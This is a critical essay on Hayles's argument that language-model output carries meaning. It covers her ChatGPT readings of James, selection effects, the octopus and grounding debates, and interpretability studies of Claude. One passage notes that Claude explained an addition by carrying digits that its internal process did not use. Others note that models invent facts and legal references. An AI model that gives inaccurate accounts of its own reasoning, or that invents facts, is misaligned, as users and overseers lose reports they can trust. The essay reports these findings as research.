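In October 2024, Hayles held several sessions with ChatGPT 3.5 about Henry James's "The Figure in the Carpet" (1896). In the story, the novelist Hugh Vereker tells the narrator, a young critic, that a hidden idea runs through all his books. The critic's friend George Corvick works it out, promises to tell his fiancée once they are married, and dies on the honeymoon. She later dies, her second husband knows nothing about the idea, and readers never learn what it is.

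Hayles chose the story because critics still disagree about it. She also saw a parallel with ChatGPT, whose figure in the carpet might be selfhood, because it has processed a vast amount of writing by people with selves but, in her view, has no human self.

In one session, ChatGPT called the young critic Hugh Vereker and said the famous novelist had no name. In another, it called the novelist "the Master", which James never does in the story. Hayles suspects the phrase "the unnamed narrator" caused the confusion, because critics use "unnamed" almost as a name. She may be right, but admirers called James himself "the Master", and he wrote another story, "The Lesson of the Master", about a young writer and an older one. A system that works by correlation could easily mix these up.

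Hayles also asked ChatGPT why Corvick succeeds where the narrator fails. It credited his "fresh perspective" and "open mind", but she finds little evidence for these in the text. When she asked whether the hidden figure might be a joke, ChatGPT agreed but described the joke more mildly, as "playful commentary".

The answer that impressed her most was about selfhood. By her summary, ChatGPT made four points:

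- The narrator seeks an identity through his search for the secret.
- He wrongly assumes that the second husband knows it.
- His sense of himself depends on what others think of him.
- His failure to find the secret hurts his self-esteem.

Hayles would have given a student an A for this answer, and says it shows "beyond doubt" how extensively language models have modeled human behavior and motives. But the answer's last two points are nearly the same, and because she paraphrases the answer, readers can't judge it for themselves.

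Hayles concludes that most of the answers are "very far from a mere probabilistic string". She adds that ChatGPT's tips for puzzled readers, which include reading carefully and not giving up, are not obvious next-word predictions. But this is very predictable advice to give students. A remark about the story that no critic had made before would be better evidence, but it would be hard to recognize as new, because people have been publishing on James for more than a century and much of that work is online. Hayles knew this and tried a few questions that she doubted critics had answered.

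ChatGPT's statements about itself are even less useful as evidence. When Hayles asked whether its own texts had hidden meanings, it replied that any such meanings came from the reader's interpretation and not from its intentions. She notes that this sounds like an argument for stochastic parrots, but she calls its next remark, that language itself allows for layers of meaning, "crucial". If ChatGPT's statements about its own texts are reliable, the first remark counts against her view, and if it is repeating what OpenAI trained it to say, she can't rely on the second.

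### Selection and comparison

Hayles produced none of the GPT-3 texts. Other people had posted them because they were striking. Gwern calls fiction "a curation problem" and estimates that one GPT-3 sample in three to five was worth showing, compared with one in fifty to a hundred from GPT-2. In the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, the philosopher Henry Shevlin warns of "obvious selection effects" in the outputs that people share. He says that anyone who used GPT-3 directly would soon run into non sequiturs and howlers.

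Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model ends its reply to a certain prompt with a memorable line 3 percent of the time. Someone who tries five times has about a 14 percent chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

If twenty people each try five times, the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 95 percent:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

When someone chooses a reply to post, a critic who reads it may mistake a rare output for something the model does often. Selection can also hide faults, since people discard dull and incoherent samples.

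The readings also lack a comparison group. If critics found the same covert protest in a student's parody of Hofstadter, the protest would tell them little about GPT-3. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They put ten questions to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and to a version of GPT-3 they had further trained on his writings, then asked people to pick out Dennett's answers. Even experts on his work had "substantial difficulty", according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *AI Impersonates Philosopher in New Study*. The test measured whether readers could tell the answers apart, not what the answers meant. Hayles could have adapted it by asking colleagues to grade unlabeled answers from ChatGPT and from students, preferably about an unpublished story.

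Hayles also pooled her ChatGPT sessions because the answers overlapped a lot. If she had reported them separately, readers could have seen which mistakes recurred. By October 2024, ChatGPT 3.5 was almost two years old and OpenAI had much better models, so its trouble with names is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

### Does the fragility still show?

Even in 2020, two paragraphs were often not enough for readers to recognize machine text. That year a self-help post by GPT-3 reached the top of Hacker News, a popular news site, and Nautilus reports that hardly anyone suspected a machine. The essays graded at Kenyon College did well too. Millière got GPT-3 to write a philosophy essay that colleagues thought could pass for a first-year student's, but it took several trials and some cherry-picking.

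Holistic News' *What We Lose When a Machine Writes the Novel* recounts a more recent case. In spring 2026, Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* after *The New York Times* presented evidence that AI had generated a substantial part of it. Ballard denied using AI and said that an editor of the first, self-published edition may have done so. If the evidence is right, a major publisher failed to notice AI writing in far more than a couple of paragraphs. But people may have revised the text heavily, so the case isn't a clean test.

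Practiced readers do better. In a 2025 experiment, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often use language models for writing to judge whether each of 300 nonfiction articles was written by a person or a machine. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one article. They relied largely on words that models overuse, and also on qualities such as formality and lack of originality. This supports Hayles's general view that machine text differs from human text. But the readers mostly noticed differences in style, whereas fragility of reference predicts mistakes about the world.

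Models still make such mistakes, though not always for the reason Hayles gives. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models invent facts because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Having a body wouldn't fix this, since a person with a full sensory life who has never learned a stranger's birthday must also either guess or admit to not knowing. Hayles's explanation works better for mistakes about coins and rooms than for invented legal references.

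Her contrast between the cup and the tree also fits current models less well than it fits GPT-3. Many now take in photographs, and a photograph of a tree is an index of that tree in Peirce's sense, because light from the tree produced it. Models can also act through tools, for example by searching a legal database to check whether a case exists before citing it. This is still very different from lifting a cup, but such a model can draw on more than other words.

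Hayles knew of early work in this direction. Her 2022 essay describes SayCan, a system in which a language model suggests steps for a task such as dealing with a spilled drink, and a second component scores them by what a robot can do. She approved of the aim but thought it a shame to waste GPT-3's verbal abilities on texts like "find a sponge".

### The 2025 interview and the "probabilistic word"

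In her April 2025 interview with Damiani, Hayles was less sure than in 2022 about how critics should read machine text. Close reading, which she traces to the New Criticism of the 1950s, assumes that an author chose every word for a reason. She doubts that this assumption holds for a model's "probabilistic word". She added that people feel the force of a poem by voicing it, if only silently, whereas a model has no breath or emotions.

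She also thought that machine writing might lead to an aesthetic that isn't based on human experience. Her example was *Dinner Depression* (2019), an AI novel that makes no sense even within a paragraph. She said there may be a standard by which one such novel is better than another, though people have no insight into it. But the book is older than GPT-3, and its incoherence may only reflect how weak the programs of the time were.

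In 2022, Hayles treated incoherence as a drawback when she discussed a novel that a neural network wrote aboard a Cadillac fitted with a camera, a microphone and GPS. She found GPT-3's texts much more suitable for analysis because the novel lacked narrative coherence. Strange choices that a capable model keeps making, even though it can write conventionally, would be better evidence of a nonhuman aesthetic.

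The "probabilistic word" fits awkwardly with Hayles's case against the stochastic parrot and with her own close readings of GPT-3, which rely heavily on phrases like "mere, unenlightened humans" and "almost but not quite".

She could still defend both the remark and the case against the stochastic parrot by distinguishing the model's word probabilities, which depend on correlations and inferences, from the partly random selection of each word. The probabilities could carry meaning in her sense even when a particular word is an accident. A critic would then need to collect many responses to the same prompt and see what recurs. The phrase "unenlightened humans" would need explaining if it appeared in forty of a hundred continuations of Gwern's parody, but if it appeared in only one, Hayles was probably interpreting an accident.

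## The case that the meaning is only the reader's

Hayles's strongest opponents think machine text has meaning only for its readers. A critic could learn which phrases are accidents by collecting more samples, but on this view no number of samples would show that the text meant anything by itself.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent behind it, or what the speaker wants to achieve. Intents concern things outside language, such as the actual window a speaker has in mind when saying "open the window." Understanding an expression means working back from e to i. A model trained only on text receives e without i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related.

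They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult and asks B to build one. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but it can reply with praise, and A will probably take this as B's sincere opinion. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

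Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2 and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice about bears, so this part of the argument is out of date. The definition still stands, because a system with no idea what a bear is could give good advice. In a passage that Bajohr (2023) quotes in *Dumb Meaning*, they also conceded that a model "might learn some aspects of meaning", such as which words are similar. They called this a "weak reflection" of actual meaning.

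The 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper explains why machine text seems meaningful. People understand one another by imagining what the other person has in mind, and they can't easily stop doing this when a machine produced the text. On this account, a model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", and readers supply the coherence.

There is good evidence that readers supply meaning themselves. In *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, Bajohr (2024) describes how the computer scientist Theo Lutz published a Christmas poem in a German youth magazine in December 1960. A program had assembled the poem at random from a list of words, but the magazine named the author only as "electronus". One reader complained about modern poets. Another did not understand the poem but liked it, and wrote, "One has the impression that there is something behind it." Only one reader worked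 out that a computer had written it.

In 1982, the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a wave that leaves marks on a beach in the shape of a Wordsworth stanza. They argued that the marks only look like words if nobody intended them. Critical Inquiry's *Again Theory* (2023), a forum for which Hayles wrote the afterword, returned to their argument in light of language models.

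### Two critics of Hayles

Hayles counts Hannes Bajohr among her opponents because he wrote in a working paper that an AI model is "nothing more than a statistical function". But his view is closer to hers than this quotation suggests. He thinks language models have "dumb meaning", which consists of relations among signs and requires no mind. He dislikes her calling computers "cognizers" because the word suggests that the system is a subject, and he denies that this meaning means anything to the model itself.

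John Cayley, a poet who writes programs, disagrees with Hayles more deeply. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents*, he questions whether "an inert, entirely rational and instrumental process" with no determinate body could have an Umwelt. If it can't, Hayles's argument fails at its first step. He offers a small program he wrote that prints 256 words picked at random from its source code. The output gave him new thoughts about Henri Bergson, a philosopher he was reading, but he did all the thinking himself.

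That is surely right about his program, but less clearly right about a language model. Cayley says he can anticipate what simpler text generators will do with their data but not what a language model will do. He also argues that the words readers see may not really be in a model's output, because the model works with tokens, many of which are not words. This argument is weak, since a printed book contains only letters.

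One of Cayley's own footnotes is a better test. In June 2026, he asked Anthropic's Claude whether his essay was right to speak of "vector spaces" in a much simpler kind of text model. Claude answered that the term was somewhat generous, because such a model really has a table of probabilities. Cayley found the exchange helpful and kept his sentence. His reading fully explains any meaning in the random words. He can say that it also made Claude's answer meaningful, but it doesn't explain why that answer was relevant and correct.

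### Can links among words be enough?

Hayles replies to Bender and her colleagues that words also get meaning from other words, and that otherwise "dictionaries would not exist". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had answered this in 1990 with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more definitions, in what Harnad called a "symbol/symbol merry-go-round". Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher the Chinese by using what they know about the world, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language could not begin.

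Dictionaries are useful, then, because their readers already understand some words. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks, with links from the words in each definition to the word defined. They found that about 1 percent of the words were enough to define all the others, directly or indirectly. Hayles is therefore right about nearly the whole vocabulary, but Harnad's objection still applies to that 1 percent.

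Her best reply is that a model's training texts connect it with fires and bears through the people who wrote them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen develop this idea in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community whose use of the word goes back to those trees. A model's words might refer in the same way, provided it counts as a member of that community.

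This is a good answer to Harnad, but it doesn't fully support Hayles's position. If the model borrows its reference from people, its "elm" means what everyone else's does, whereas she argues that the model's meanings are its own. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, also accept that statistical patterns in text reflect part of meaning, but they credit this to the people whose language use created the patterns.

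Systems that also train on images are in a stronger position. Bajohr discusses CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match photographs with captions. Researchers found single units in it that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Harnad had hoped to ground symbols by connecting neural networks to sensors, so his objection in its original form doesn't apply to such systems.

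### Does meaning need something at stake?

Even if words carry meaning into a model, nothing may matter to the model. Hayles's own sources raise this problem. Fields and Levin hold that bacteria spend energy only on detecting differences they can act on. In a passage that Hayles quotes, they call meaning "a game with two players". The organism picks out certain differences, and the environment determines which were worth picking out, since bacteria that follow the wrong chemical die.

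A language model has no such losses when it writes something false. A data center uses about as much electricity to generate a false sentence as a true one of the same length, and a company pays the bill.

Hayles could reply that training does something similar. A network has a limited number of parameters, and training strengthens the distinctions that improve its predictions and weakens others, so the network comes to represent mostly differences that are useful for prediction. The training text plays the role of the environment. The analogy explains fairly well why a network represents some things and not others. But a network doesn't keep itself running by predicting well in the way that a bacterium stays alive by getting things right.

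Hayles also suggests looking at lineages instead of individuals. She cites the physicist Sara Walker, who counts as life anything that only evolution and selection can produce. On this definition AI belongs to the human lineage, and people supply what the machines need, as partners in a symbiosis do. Companies do drop models that perform badly and build on those that perform well, much as farmers select wheat. But a wheat plant has something at stake because it can wither, not because farmers chose its ancestors.

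Fields and Levin's rule may be too strict for complex animals. Hayles remarks in a note that cats and cows investigate things of no immediate use to them. But a curious cat still has a life that can go well or badly. The objection is therefore a serious problem for her claim that texts have meanings "for the program itself", and less of a problem for the weaker claim that something in the program carries information about elms or bears.

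### Telling the model's meaning from the reader's

Hayles knew that critics might project their own meanings onto machine text. She answered that literary criticism has always had to separate what is in a text from what readers bring to it. But critics of human writing can check their readings against letters, drafts and the author's other books, whereas Hayles had only GPT-3's output. She wrote that the hidden layers, which lie between a network's input and output, prevent people from knowing "how it knows".

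One way to avoid the problem is to deny that any text has meaning. The forum post *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)* says that meaning exists only in readers' heads, since otherwise people could understand texts in languages they had never learned. But this argument applies as much to Henry James's writing as to ChatGPT's, and it leaves open whether anything inside a model does part of what a reader's mind does in understanding a text.

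Researchers can now partly answer this by looking inside the models. In an early example from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, although it had never been shown a board.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a full-sized model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for its internal workings out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that tend to occur with a particular concept. They had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin", though the word "Texas" was not in the prompt. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to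 "Sacramento".

People choose the labels for such features, so they could be projecting meaning here too. But if "Texas" were only a label in the researchers' minds, swapping the features would not have produced the right capital of another state. Swapping features is a much better test than reading the output closely, though it is far from complete, since the team got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

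Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a more negative result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' paths very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity. The forces it predicted followed no sensible law, and the formula that fit them best changed from one sample to another.

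These results complicate Hayles's statement in the Antikythera essay that a language model has "no model of the world, only a model of language". Claude gets its answer by using facts about places, namely that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. It would be more accurate to say that language models have a patchy model of the world as people have described it, though Vafa's experiment shows that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish even that. Bender and Koller could accept all of this, because they tie meaning to communicative intent, and a model can represent Texas without having any such intent.

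Another study from Anthropic fits Hayles's idea of an Umwelt better. A person writing text with a fixed line width can see whether the next word will fit, but Claude 3.5 Haiku receives only tokens, so it has to keep count of the characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve and compares it with the line width. They could disrupt the count by inserting characters such as "@@", much as an optical illusion misleads the eye. Detecting and acting on line length isn't the same as grasping what a sentence means, but it is the kind of nonhuman sensitivity to text that Hayles's theory predicts, and the researchers found it without interpreting prose.

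### Proofs, code and the next word

Hayles counts mathematical proofs, along with working code, among the things that next-word probability alone could never produce. But the probability of any text can be broken down word by word:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor in the formula is the probability of a word given all the words before it. The formula is equally true of a mathematician's proofs. It describes the form of the output but doesn't specify how the probabilities are produced, which could involve any amount of reasoning.

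Hayles's argument does succeed against the cruder view that the model looks up which words have followed which in its training data. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, far too many for any collection of text to contain, so a lookup table would have no entry for most new sentences. The "Stochastic Parrots" phrase about stitching together observed sequences suggests something like this view.

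Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude can plan a later word while still producing text one token at a time. When Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were active before the line began. In a test on 25 poems, the researchers inserted a different planned word, and the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time.

Inferring a particular process from a correct result is just as risky. When Claude was asked to add 36 and 59, it answered 95 and explained that it had carried the one. In fact, one path inside the model had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Hayles herself mentions a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older coding problems and none of ten newer ones, which suggests that it had memorized the older answers. Later models solve new problems and write proofs that a computer can check. But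 the checker confirms only that each step follows the rules, which it can do without understanding the steps.

Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do. But they said that unit tests, short pieces of code that state what result a program should give, lie on the border between form and intent. Real collections of code are full of such tests, and developers also train models by running the code the models write and rewarding correct results. Success at programming is therefore good evidence that models can learn what programs do, but not that they can learn it from form alone.

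### What each side thinks is at stake

Hayles says calling machine text meaningless "smacks of hubris". She says people have done great harm to other species by assuming that only humans create meaning, and she doesn't want them to repeat the mistake with machines. In the later essay, she hopes a broader idea of cognition will weaken the human-centered thinking she blames for destroying ecosystems.

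The worry about hubris is a reason to examine machines fairly, but it isn't evidence that they have meanings. Someone can credit bacteria and forests with meaning and still deny it to ChatGPT, as Deacon and Wheeler might. Cayley says he sympathizes with Hayles's attack on human exceptionalism but rejects her conclusion.

Hayles's critics worry more about users. Bajohr argues that AI has relied on deception since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for human. Sometimes people knowingly play along, as when they talk politely to Siri, but they can slip into believing the deception. Bajohr retells a story by the journalist John Seabrook, who was about to write to his son that he was "pleased" when Gmail suggested "proud of you". Seabrook felt that the machine had been more thoughtful than he was.

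Bajohr also points out that readers normally trust a writer to vouch for the text, and nobody vouches for a chatbot's sentences in this way. He cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT made things up in 69 percent of its answers to legal questions. The figure is out of date, but people still have to check what a model tells them.

These dangers don't depend much on who is right about meaning. Hayles also tells users to be cautious and warns them about invented references. A lawyer who relies on an invented reference is mistaken about whether it is true. It could mislead the lawyer only because it had a clear meaning, that a court had decided a certain case.
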